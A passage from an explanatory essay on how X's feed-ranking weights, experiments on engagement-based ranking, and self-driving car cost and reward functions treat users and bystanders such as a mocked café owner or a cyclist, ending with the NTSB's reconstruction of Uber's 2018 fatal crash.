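| Not interested | −43.2 | 0.05% | −0.022 | 0.25% | −0.108 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | −0.002 | 0.01% | −0.023 |
| **Total** | | | **0.116** | | **0.129** |

The café post ranks higher, although the viewer is less likely to like it, five times as likely to dismiss it and ten times as likely to report it. If the model estimated her chance of reporting it at 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the café post's score would drop to 0.105 and the bus post would rank higher.

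X's ranking formula multiplies each weight by the probability that one particular viewer will take an action. It doesn't count the likes or reports that a post has already received. After X published the weights, many people divided the weight for a report (234) by the weight for a like (0.5) and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a note the next day to correct them.

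According to the same note, the negative weights are so large because X's model predicts that a report is, on average, more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so a small weight on reports would hardly affect any score. If the average predicted chance of a like is p, the like term adds 0.5p to an average post's score, and the report term subtracts less than 234 × p/1000, or 0.234p. The large weight therefore only partly makes up for how rare reports are. For reports to count as much as likes on an average post, their weight would have to be more negative than −500.

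This makes the published numbers harder to interpret, because each one combines how much X cares about an action with how often people take it. A mute has almost twice the weight of a block, which may be because X considers mutes a worse sign or because its users mute less often than they block.

JOPR describes several adjustments that X makes after computing the weighted sum. Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep 75 percent of their score. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5 percent and a third keeps 43.75 percent, with a minimum of 25 percent. A last step spreads out posts that are too similar.

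### What X changed before and after August

X had already acted against ragebait in July 2026. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, said the company knew that angry replies were causing people to see more of the posts that angered them, so it gave more weight to predicted replies to friends' posts. He was responding to a study that found a mismatch between users' stated values and the posts X's feed amplified. Bier said the change cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but X has not published data to support that figure. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as calling the change a "15x boost." According to JOPR, however, the code adds 15 to the reply weight of 5, which makes replies count four times as much. The boost applies to original posts when the author and viewer follow each other.

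If the reporter and the viewer followed each other, the bus post would rise to 0.266 and rank well above the café post. If the man who mocks the café owner were the mutual friend instead, his post would rise to 0.729. The bonus depends on who is talking to whom, so even an angry reply to a friend earns it.

The weight on "not interested" has kept changing. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an early December thread by Mick, a commentator who reads each release with an AI model's help, gives it as −43.2 for August, −47.52 for late September, −52.272 for mid-October, −53.07 for early November and −55.72 for December. The first two increases are exactly 10 percent and the last is 5 percent, which looks more like people adjusting the weight by hand than fitting it to data. Mick also gives the weight of a like as 0.708, up from 0.5. A "not interested" therefore cancelled out about 86 likes in August and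 79 in December, although its weight rose relative to those of replies and shares.

With these two new weights and the others unchanged, the bus post scores 0.131 and the café post 0.106, so their order reverses. The viewer's chance of replying to the café post would now have to be at least 4.5 percent for it to outscore the bus post. With the August weights, the threshold was about 3.7 percent. With Twitter's 2023 weights, it was 2.6 percent, leaving aside the bonus for replies that the author responds to.

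In November X added labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to X's description of the reply label, predicted replies to a post with that label no longer count. Mick thinks this is already in effect but couldn't confirm it, because one switch is missing from the public code. With the reply label, the café post would lose 0.2 points and fall below zero. X ranks posts with negative scores below all others.

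Elon Musk, who owns X, announced in October that new models would better predict how long people view a post and whether they read it to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* notes that X has not said how much these predictions will count. Mick also found a term for finishing a video, but its weight was zero.

### Whose actions, and whose interests

All the weights listed for August 2026 apply to actions the viewer might take. The largest positive weight in 2023 was for a reply that the author then responded to, so it also required a second person to act.

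X's later adjustments give authors some protection. One adjustment can lift a post toward the 15th or 16th place in the feed if its author has fewer than 1,000 followers and the post has had fewer than 1,000 views. To protect advertisers, X may also rearrange posts after ranking so that advertisements appear only beside content it considers safe for brands.

The café owner's position is much weaker, because she affects the score only through what the viewer might do about a post that mocks her. Antipov explains that X uses a person's negative reactions for ranking only when the post appeared in their own feed. If a friend sends her the link and she reports the post, her report doesn't affect the ranking the way a report from the home feed would. Even reactions from the feed mainly affect recommendations to people who behave similarly. Her report may still reach X's moderators, and X has labels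 for abusive posts. According to Mick, a post labeled as an insult never reaches the main feed of people who don't follow its author. The label works as a constraint on what strangers see in that feed, but the man's followers can still see the post.

People who don't use the platform can't like, reply to or report anything. A Polish voter without a Facebook account is still affected by the parties that changed their tone to suit Facebook's formula. Laws occasionally protect such people. For example, JOPR found that X's code includes a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections, which removes certain posts from recommendations to comply with electoral law.

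### The companies' case for engagement

Companies that rank by engagement argue that people's actions show what they want. TikTok has said that it weights behaviors "based on their value to a user." Actions are also plentiful, and Netflix came to rely more on viewing than on ratings because it had far more viewing data. Companies often give more weight to actions that take more effort, as Facebook did with emoji, and they also count signs of displeasure. Narayanan approved of Twitter's large negative weights because they let people improve their feeds by indicating what they don't want.

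The companies can also point out that they survey users. Employees consult the results, among other things, when they choose weights, and X sometimes puts a survey in the 12th position in the feed. Facebook reduced political content in 2021 partly because of user surveys.

This is a reasonable defense for many posts. Someone who copies a link to send to a friend probably found it worth sharing. The defense is weakest for replies and comments, because people also write them to object. In the study Bier was responding to, replies made up only 6.8 percent of interactions, but it was in replies that the posts users engaged with didn't match their stated values.

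Surveys help only if their results can change the formula. In the summer of 2018 Facebook's users said their feeds had become worse, but in 2020 Zuckerberg was still unwilling to accept a material loss in the meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric. Surveys of users also can't measure how a post harmed people who never saw it.

### Three criteria for a weight

Milli, Pierson and Garg offer a more systematic way to choose weights, based on three properties of each behavior. Value-faithfulness is how well the behavior indicates that a user would value an item on reflection. Strategy-robustness is how hard it is for content creators to manipulate the behavior. Noisiness is how much error there is in predicting it.

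In their model, two producers compete to be ranked first for one user, who is better off if the more valuable item wins. A behavior's value-faithfulness is the expected difference between its predictions for the better and the worse item. If producers don't try to manipulate the ranking, the best weight for the user is proportional to

value-faithfulness ÷ variance of the prediction.

Suppose likes have a value-faithfulness of 6 and a variance of 9, while clicks have a value-faithfulness of 2 and a variance of 1. Likes should get a weight of 0.67 and clicks a weight of 2. Clicks are a weaker sign of what the user values, but they get three times the weight because the system can predict them much more accurately.

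When the two producers manipulate the ranking, they put in equal effort and cancel each other out, so the user still gets the better item as often as before. The effort leaves the producers worse off, and they do best when the weights favor behaviors that are hard to manipulate. This result depends on an item's true value staying fixed whatever the producer does. The Polish party said it had changed the posts themselves, which could leave readers worse off even if every party did the same.

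The model also leaves out the café owner, since it includes only users and producers. But in the researchers' test on about 70 million web links shared on Facebook, the weights that served users best also reduced misinformation and raised the quality of the linked sites, although the researchers had targeted neither. In that data, the interests of people outside the formula partly coincided with those of users. However, people had shared these links under Facebook's existing ranking, and publishers might have produced different material if the weights had changed.

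## Whom do engagement scores serve, according to the experiments?

Outside researchers can't change the weights on X or Facebook, but they can record what volunteers see in their ranked feeds and use a browser extension to rearrange those feeds. Their studies bear on three separate questions: whether a feed gives users what they say they want, whether it harms them, and whether it harms anyone else. The evidence on the first question is fairly good, at least for X, but there is almost none on the third.

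### Users' values and X's feed

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, recruited 715 active X users in the United States in the fall of 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Nikita Bier was responding to this study when he described X's change to its reply predictions. Participants reported their values using a psychological scheme of 19 values, including tradition, caring and the preservation of nature. They also installed an extension that recorded their "Following" feed, which comes from accounts they chose, and their "For You" feed, which X ranks. A language model labeled the values expressed in each post.

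The researchers then estimated which values made X more likely to promote a post from an account the user followed. X's ranking favored posts that expressed rule-following, security and tradition, and demoted those that expressed caring, dependability or concern for nature.

To compare this with what each person cared about, Epstein and colleagues used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The average correlation was 0.30 between people's values and the posts of the accounts they followed, and −0.15 between their values and the values X promoted. So people had picked accounts that suited them, but X's ranking slightly favored the values they cared less about. A replication gave −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans, so the negative result is fairly solid for Democrats and doubtful for Republicans.

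The researchers looked for an explanation in what participants did during the next 24 hours:

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Values X promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |

Epstein and colleagues suspect a loop in which Democrats reply to posts they object to, X weights those replies heavily, and they then see more such posts, but they write that nobody has yet tested this causally. The sample of replies is also small. The first three rows of the table come from 961 actions by 149 people, so if 6.8 percent of those actions were replies, the third row is based on about 65 replies. Andrew Myers writes in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that users engage more with content they disagree with, but the table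 shows the opposite for likes and reposts.

Holding a value is also different from wanting to read posts that express it. Someone who values caring may want to know about a hospital that neglects its patients. The study didn't ask participants whether they wanted to see particular posts.

### Asking about each tweet

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants saw these roughly twenty tweets in random order. For each tweet, they answered questions about the author's emotions, their own emotions and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also described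 how the tweet made them feel about each political side.

The table gives the difference between Twitter's ranking and the chronological feed, in standard deviations. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Effect of Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward a political out-group | +0.24 |
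| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Across all tweets, Twitter's ranking gave people slightly more of what they said they wanted than a plain list of recent tweets would have, but it did worse than the plain list with political tweets. In Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so a company that measured only time spent would have seen no problem.

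The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. The comparison with the chronological feed may understate ranking's effect, because people follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them, and those accounts' posts then appear in both feeds.

### What the stated-preference ranking made worse

Milli and colleagues used the same answers to simulate a different feed. They gave each tweet 1 point if the reader wanted tweets like it, 0 if the reader was indifferent and −1 if the reader didn't want them, then kept the ten with the most points. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan tweets.

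The new ranking reduced hostility toward the reader's own side, but the share of political tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. Partisan tweets became rarer almost entirely because tweets from the other side disappeared. Readers' opinions of the other side were not significantly better than after they read the engagement-ranked tweets.

The simulation could only reorder about twenty tweets, half of which the engagement ranking had selected. Readers might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if the pool had contained more of them. A platform could test this because it has far more posts to choose from.

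### Moving hostile posts up and down

Milli and colleagues measured reactions to single tweets. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed people's feeds for a week and measured how they felt afterwards. They reported the results in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), and the final version appeared in *Science* in 2025.

The study included 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X during the 2024 election season. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, social distrust and support for undemocratic practices. Posts that expressed at least four counted as polarizing and made up about a tenth of what participants saw. After three days with no changes, a browser extension pushed these posts far down the feed for some participants, cutting the number they saw by 91 percent.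 In a parallel experiment, it added more of them to other participants' feeds, raising exposure by 23 percent. Each experiment had its own control group.

Participants who saw fewer polarizing posts rated their warmth toward the other party 2.1 degrees higher on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees lower. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of change in American partisan feeling. The confidence interval for the increase in warmth runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate.

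In short surveys inside the feed, anger fell by 5 points out of 100 and sadness by almost 4 when the posts moved down, and both rose by similar amounts when the feed contained more of them. Emotions did not differ significantly in the survey after the experiment. The surveys inside the feed are the clearest evidence in these studies that some posts make users feel worse, though the effect seems to wear off quickly.

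Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement, and conclude that platforms could probably show fewer polarizing posts without losing much engagement. Participants who saw fewer of these posts reshared 0.46 percent of posts, against 0.74 percent in the control group, and liked 4.15 percent, against 4.96 percent. Chance could account for both differences, but they still give an executive worried about losing reshares reason to doubt that conclusion.

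The experiment tests how polarizing posts affect people. The evidence on whether X's formula favors such posts is indirect. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but polarizing political posts drew no more than moderate ones. A formula that rewards engagement may therefore spread hostility mainly by promoting political posts in general.

### Switching the ranking on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested X's own ranking. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay there for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 had been using the ranked one, X's default. The researchers could therefore measure the effects of switching the ranking on and switching it off separately.

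Switching the ranking on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For instance, people who switched it on were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect.

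The difference probably arises because people find accounts through the ranked feed and keep following them after they turn the ranking off. Among people who started with the chronological feed, 11.7 percent of those who switched to the ranked feed followed a conservative account by the end, compared with 8 percent of those who didn't switch.

Neither switch changed which party people identified with, how they felt about the two parties, or how satisfied they were with life. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that opinions about current issues change faster than political identities, which may take more than a few weeks to shift. A coarse question about life satisfaction could also miss small changes in well-being.

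The survey answers show that a feed can shift people's politics even when nothing in its published list of terms refers to politics. A change of opinion isn't a harm in itself. Someone who changes her mind after reading new arguments may be better or worse informed, and we can't tell which from the survey answers.

These results also help interpret the best-known null finding. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues' summary, people used the platforms less and saw substantially different political content, but their attitudes and polarization did not detectably change. Related experiments that changed how much people saw from like-minded sources also found no effect.

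The Meta experiment is good evidence that a few months without feed ranking won't undo whatever ranking has done, but weak evidence about what ranking did in the first place. It only switched ranking off, for people who had already lived with it, and doing that on X had no effect either. The experiment is therefore weak support for the conclusion many people drew from it, that ranking has little political influence. The comparison with X doesn't prove that ranking changed anyone's politics on Facebook, because the platforms differ and the experiments took place in different years.

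### People who are not the user

All of these field experiments compare one group of users with another, so they can't detect harm that affects both groups equally. Suppose political parties write nastier posts because the ranking rewards them, as the parties told Facebook's researchers, and everyone in the country comes to trust politicians five points less. The drop would be the same for people with ranked feeds, people with chronological feeds and people who have never opened an account, so the experiment would show no difference between its two groups.

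Economists call such changes general equilibrium effects. Milli and colleagues point out that neither the Meta research nor their own covers them. A reader who switches to a chronological feed still gets posts written for the ranked one. To detect these effects, a platform would have to change the formula for entire regions, wait for publishers and politicians to adapt, and compare those regions with others. None of the studies here did this, and outsiders can't do it without the platform's help.

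| Study | What users say they want | Effects on users | Effects on other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | General values only | Not measured | Not measured |
| Milli and colleagues | Asked about each tweet | Emotions after each tweet | Only readers' opinions of the other side |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Not measured | Emotions during and after the week | Only warmth toward the other party |
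| Gauthier and colleagues | Not measured | Life satisfaction, opinions | Only feelings about the parties |

The last column lists feelings that users reported. A colder view of the other party may lead a user to treat a neighbor badly, but no one studied what happened to the neighbors. Nor did anyone interview people like the café owner, whom others discuss in posts she may never see.

### Does engagement reveal preference?

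Companies mainly defend engagement scores by arguing that people's behavior shows what they want. Economists have long tended to trust choices over survey answers, because answers may not predict behavior and people may say what they think the researcher wants to hear.

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, directly compared recommendations based on actual preferences with those based on ideal preferences. They first had 898 people rate news articles by how much they actually wanted to read each one and how much they would ideally want to. They used these ratings to train models to predict both preferences for new people. Then they gave each of 6,488 new participants one recommendation, based on predicted actual preference, predicted ideal preference or chance. The two models picked different articles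 for 2,504 people, with the actual-preference model more likely to pick a paternity scandal and the ideal-preference model more likely to pick personal finance tips.

| Result (scales run from 1 to 7) | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
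| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People were also willing to pay about a fifth more for the service that followed their ideals. So clicks showed what people would enjoy but were a poor guide to what they would be glad to have read. These results call for some caution, because all participants eventually had to read the recommended article, and they read only one. A person who thinks she ought to read about pensions may also report being better off for that reason alone. The researchers didn't check whether anybody's finances improved.

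Together with the audits, this shows that the companies' claim is true of some actions and false of others. Reposts and likes on X fit people's values reasonably well, but replies hardly fit them at all. It is also hard to infer people's preferences from how they use any feed, because the platform selects what they see. A woman who replies to an insulting post on X chose to answer it rather than ignore it, but X had already chosen to show her that post instead of another.

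### Are stated preferences any better?

An obvious objection is that people give respectable answers to surveys and then go back to reading about scandals. In *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content*, a survey of 511 Americans, respondents disapproved of the divisive posts they believed go viral, but saying so takes little effort. The young adults interviewed for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found feeds based on their stated preferences more satisfying, but also more "socially appropriate," which fits this objection.

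But Milli and colleagues' results count against the simplest version of this objection, that participants merely wanted to look good. Such participants would have turned down tweets that attacked the other side, but these participants kept about as many as Twitter's ranking had given them. Their answers seem to have been fairly honest, and people do want some things that are bad for others.

Whether ranking by stated preference shows people more or less of other groups may depend on how the groups are defined. In research on Facebook, Agan and co-authors defined groups by race or religion and found that ranking by engagement showed people more of their own group than ranking by stated preference did. Milli and colleagues contrast this with their own findings on political groups, where the pattern was reversed. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds built on users' values could become "value echo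 chambers," though he guessed that many people also value variety.

A more practical problem is that platforms have far fewer survey answers than user actions to learn from. One way to address this is to let users set the weights. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had people choose which values their Twitter feeds should favor, then asked them to tell the new feed from the original. They could, but less reliably as they combined more values, which suggests that even users who pick their own terms may lose track of what those terms do.

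Platforms can use more than one kind of evidence. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that many companies already use predicted survey answers in their rankings, and that doing so can keep users coming back.

In one ranking, Milli and colleagues broke ties in the reader's stated preference by placing the less hostile tweet higher instead of choosing at random. Twenty tweets with only three possible scores produce many ties, and this small change greatly reduced hostile tweets without showing readers more of their own side. The tiebreaker works like an extra term with a tiny weight, since it never overrides the reader's answer. It would not help the café owner, because it counts only hostility toward a political group.

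## What does a self-driving car's cost function count, and how does it divide risk?

Like the café owner on X, a cyclist beside a self-driving car isn't the customer, and the software accounts for her only through what its designers chose to measure. But her main interest, avoiding injury, is easier to measure than the café owner's. The car's sensors can usually detect her, and engineers can estimate how likely the car is to hit her and how badly a collision would hurt her.

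A self-driving car's planner is the software that decides where the car goes next. A common kind generates many possible paths, scores each with a cost function, briefly follows the lowest-scoring path, and then repeats the process. In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gerdes and Thornton (2016) show how engineers might build such a function and where it takes people outside the car into account.

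### From lane keeping to traffic law

Gerdes and Thornton begin with a car that should follow a set path, such as the middle of its lane. The planner predicts how far the car will be from that path at several moments, squares those distances and adds them up. A second term counts changes in the steering angle, because sudden steering makes the ride less smooth and wears out parts:

cost = C1 · (sum of squared distances from the path) + C2 · (sum of changes in steering angle)

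Suppose the car can take a bend in two ways. The gentle way drifts 50 centimeters off the path at two moments and takes 4 degrees of steering. The tight way drifts 10 centimeters at two moments but takes 10 degrees. If C1 is 10 and C2 is 1, the gentle way has a cost of 9 and the tight way 10.2. If the engineer doubles C1, the costs become 14 and 10.4, and the car takes the tight way. The engineer would probably see this as a choice between comfort and precision. But if a cyclist is riding beside the lane, the gentle way's extra 40 centimeters of drift may bring the car closer to her, and neither term measures her distance from the car.

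An engineer could add a cost for hitting people, but Gerdes and Thornton advise against simply weighting a collision a thousand or a million times as heavily as a turn of the wheel. Such unequal weights cause numerical problems that can make the car steer or brake erratically, and they obscure how much more important one goal is than the other. Gerdes and Thornton instead make avoiding collisions a constraint, so the planner searches only paths that hit nobody, even if those paths require abrupt steering.

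Sometimes no such path exists. The planner then replaces the constraint with a very high cost and looks for the path that violates it least. Engineers call this a soft constraint. By giving different collisions different costs, they can set an order of priority:

1. The car should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. It should not hit another vehicle, unless avoiding the vehicle means hitting a pedestrian or cyclist.
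3. It should not hit any other object, unless avoiding the object means hitting a person or vehicle.

These rules count collisions rather than injuries, because software can recognize a pedestrian much more reliably than it can forecast her injuries. Gerdes and Thornton accept that the result will sometimes be worse overall, for instance when a car causes expensive damage to avoid slightly hurting someone. They also mention that a car avoiding its own collision might make a crash between other vehicles unavoidable. The three rules don't count that crash, although engineers could add a constraint for it.

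Counting injuries brings other problems. A car that gave most weight to its occupants might hit a pedestrian rather than another vehicle, since that would usually injure the occupants less. A car that minimized everyone's injuries might hit a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, because the helmeted rider is more likely to survive. Gerdes and Thornton take the helmet example from the engineer Noah Goodall and point out that such a car would discourage people from wearing helmets.

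Gerdes and Thornton think most traffic law works better as a cost than as another constraint. Drivers cross a double yellow line to get around a double-parked van, and they weigh driving a few miles per hour over the limit against the chance of a ticket. A car that never crossed the line would stop behind the van and block the traffic behind it. The table uses invented costs to show three ways of treating the same blocked lane.

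| Treatment of the lane markings | Stop and wait | Pass on the left | Pass on the shoulder | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint on both sides | 60 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Stop |
| Passing zone, low cost for the center line | 60 | 13 | 38 | Left |
| Poor view ahead, high cost for the center line | 60 | 508 | 38 | Shoulder |

In all three cases, the constraint against hitting other road users still applies. The car may pass on the left only if nothing is coming.

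### How many crashes would a published reward function accept?

Some researchers train driving software by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and learns which ones earn the most points. The formula for these points, called the reward function, does the same job as a cost function, except that higher is better. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used this method and examined ten closely. For nine of those, they could calculate how the reward function traded progress against crashes.

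The first comparison was between a car that stays parked and one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher score. A program that perfectly optimized any of those seven would set off even if a crash was certain.

Knox and colleagues then calculated how often a car could crash before driving scored no better than staying parked. The break-even point is the success rate p at which

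score(parked) = p · score(successful trip) + (1 − p) · score(crash).

Suppose a successful 10-kilometer trip scores 100, staying parked scores 0 and crashing halfway scores −100. Driving then scores the same on average as staying parked if half of all trips end in a crash, or one crash every 15 kilometers. To raise that break-even point to a million kilometers between crashes, the designer would have to score a crash at about −10 million, which is 100,000 times the value of a successful trip.

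The researchers roughly estimated how often a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver crashes. All nine functions would rate driving above parking even for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often. One of the nine papers presented its task as a racing video game, so real safety standards don't apply to it. All nine are research papers and don't show what commercial robotaxis optimize.

A low crash penalty helps early in training, when the program crashes constantly and a high penalty would teach it never to move. But Knox and colleagues argue that designers can raise the penalty to the proper level as the driving improves. All eight research teams that described their process to them had adjusted the terms or weights by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. A team that works this way can get decent driving in its own simulator without ever deciding how many crashes are acceptable.

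In 13 of the 19 papers, the reward function rewarded driving habits, such as staying in the center of the lane, as well as outcomes. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues list many outcomes that a full function should cover, including fuel, passengers' comfort, pollution and effects on pedestrians, cyclists and nearby residents.

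One proposal is to express every term in the cost function in money, which would give them a common unit. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million, so a one-in-a-million risk of death would cost $11.60. Using money settles how to weigh safety against time, but the designer still has to decide whose losses to include.

### Three ways past a cyclist

Suppose a car has to overtake a cyclist on a narrow road. It can move partly into the oncoming lane (path A), move farther into that lane (path B) or stay close to her (path C). The table gives each person's risk as chances in a million of a serious injury. For each path, the first number is the passenger's risk and the second is the cyclist's.

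| What the planner minimizes | A (1, 6) | B (4, 4) | C (0, 9) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger's risk | 1 | 4 | 0 | C |
| Sum of both risks | 7 | 8 | 9 | A |
| Risk to the worst-off person | 6 | 4 | 9 | B |
| Difference between the two | 5 | 0 | 9 | B |

The sensors and forecasts are the same in every row. The car takes path C if its cost function counts only the passenger's risk, path A if it minimizes total risk, and path B if it minimizes the risk to whoever is worst off. The passenger's risk is three in a million higher on path B than on path A, and the cyclist's is two in a million lower.

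*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) combines several such rules in one planner. The paper defines a person's risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. Harm is scored from 0 to 1, based on the chance of serious injury in US crash records. It depends on the speeds and masses of those involved, the angle of the collision and the part of the vehicle that is hit. The formula ignores age, gender and property damage.

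Cyclists fare badly when a planner counts only harm to its passenger, because they weigh much less than the car. The harm formula uses the sudden change in each party's velocity. If an 1,800-kilogram car at 10 meters per second hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms with her bicycle, her velocity changes by about 9.5 meters per second and the car's by about 0.5, so such a planner would calculate little harm from the collision.

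The Munich cost function adds terms for comfort and mobility to a risk cost with four parts:

- **Total risk** is the sum of everyone's risks, divided by the number of road users.
- **Equality** is the average difference in risk between each pair of road users.
- **The worst-off** term is the greatest harm that anybody could suffer, however unlikely it is. The worst-off row in the table above uses risk instead, so it does take probability into account.
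- **Responsibility** subtracts part of the risk to people who helped to cause the danger.

The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk. It may choose a path above this limit only if it can't find one within the limit, and it then ignores comfort and mobility until it can. In the overtaking example, a limit of 5 for each person would leave only path B, and a limit of 8 would rule out path C.

If the planner adds the average risk and the difference with equal weight, the totals for the three paths are 8.5, 4 and 13.5, and the car takes path B. If the weight on the difference falls below a tenth of the weight on the average, the car takes path A. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights to a social consensus, but suggest that countries or even individuals might want different ones. A passenger who could lower the weight on the difference below that threshold would reduce her own risk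 from 4 to 1 and raise the risk to the cyclist, who could not change the weights, from 4 to 6.

### Discounting the risk of people at fault

The most contentious part of the Munich design is the responsibility term, which gives less weight to the risk faced by road users who break traffic rules or could have avoided the danger. Drivers of motor vehicles always bear a little responsibility, because heavy vehicles bring more danger to the road. Geisslinger and colleagues think the term is fair and would also deter people from stepping in front of self-driving cars just because they know the cars will stop.

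Suppose the cyclist has broken a rule and the planner minimizes the sum of the two risks. If it discounts her risk by half, it still takes path A. Once the discount passes two thirds, path C has the lowest sum. The Munich group never allows a full discount, but in this example any discount above two thirds leads to the same path as a full one.

The planner also has to determine who is at fault. Geisslinger and colleagues discuss the philosopher Antti Kauppinen's objection that a person may run into the road out of carelessness or because someone is chasing her. They concede that software will often lack the information to tell which is the case.

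### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish one that minimized only the car's own risk and a standard one that didn't consider risk. They ran each through 2,000 simulated traffic scenes. In their own planner, they gave each principle equal weight but left out the responsibility term because the simulated road users couldn't react to the car.

The researchers compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users under the Munich planner and the selfish one. The car's own risk was similar under both, but the risk to others was much lower under the Munich planner, especially for cyclists and pedestrians. Cyclists and pedestrians still faced higher risks than people in vehicles, because a collision harms them more. In the simulated crashes, however, the total harm to road users outside the car was similar under both planners, which the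 researchers attribute partly to the small number of crashes. The Munich planner therefore reduced the risks it was designed to reduce, but the evidence that it reduces actual injuries is weak.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, report that another group criticized the Munich principles because they can conflict, as reducing total risk and protecting the worst-off person do in the overtaking example. Tolksdorf and colleagues themselves object that the Munich planner considers uncertainty only from the car's point of view. A self-driving car in another driver's blind spot may have an exact planned path, but that driver doesn't know where the car is going.

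Researchers tested three planners in 683 simulated scenes. One counted only the risk to the car, another counted only the risk to other road users, and a third weighted the two equally. Compared with the planner that counted only the car's risk, the equal-weight planner raised the car's risk by 7.5 to 8.7 percent and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. Counting only other road users produced the highest total risk, because it put the car in much more danger and protected other road users little more than equal weighting did.

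These percentages depend on how uncertain the researchers assumed other drivers to be. They set three levels of uncertainty by hand because good models of what other drivers expect don't yet exist. Their formula also leaves out crashes between two other road users, the same gap Gerdes and Thornton mentioned.

### Uber's fatal crash in 2018

Companies keep the cost functions of deployed cars mostly secret. An outsider who sees a car pass too close to a cyclist can't tell whether the car got her position wrong, predicted that she would turn away, or located her correctly but had a cost function that gave her safety too little weight. Investigators with access to the car's logs can sometimes distinguish between these explanations.

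On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the car's decisions from its data. The times below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

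| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected her and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object that would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, at first one that would stay still |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it |
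| 1.2 | Recognized a bicycle in the car's path and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown |

The changing labels were a failure of perception, and two design choices in the forecasting software made it much worse. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where the pedestrian had been, so it couldn't detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It also gave pedestrians an expected destination only if they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it had to predict a crossing from the person's movement, which it could do only if it kept recognizing them as a pedestrian. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* concludes that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians."

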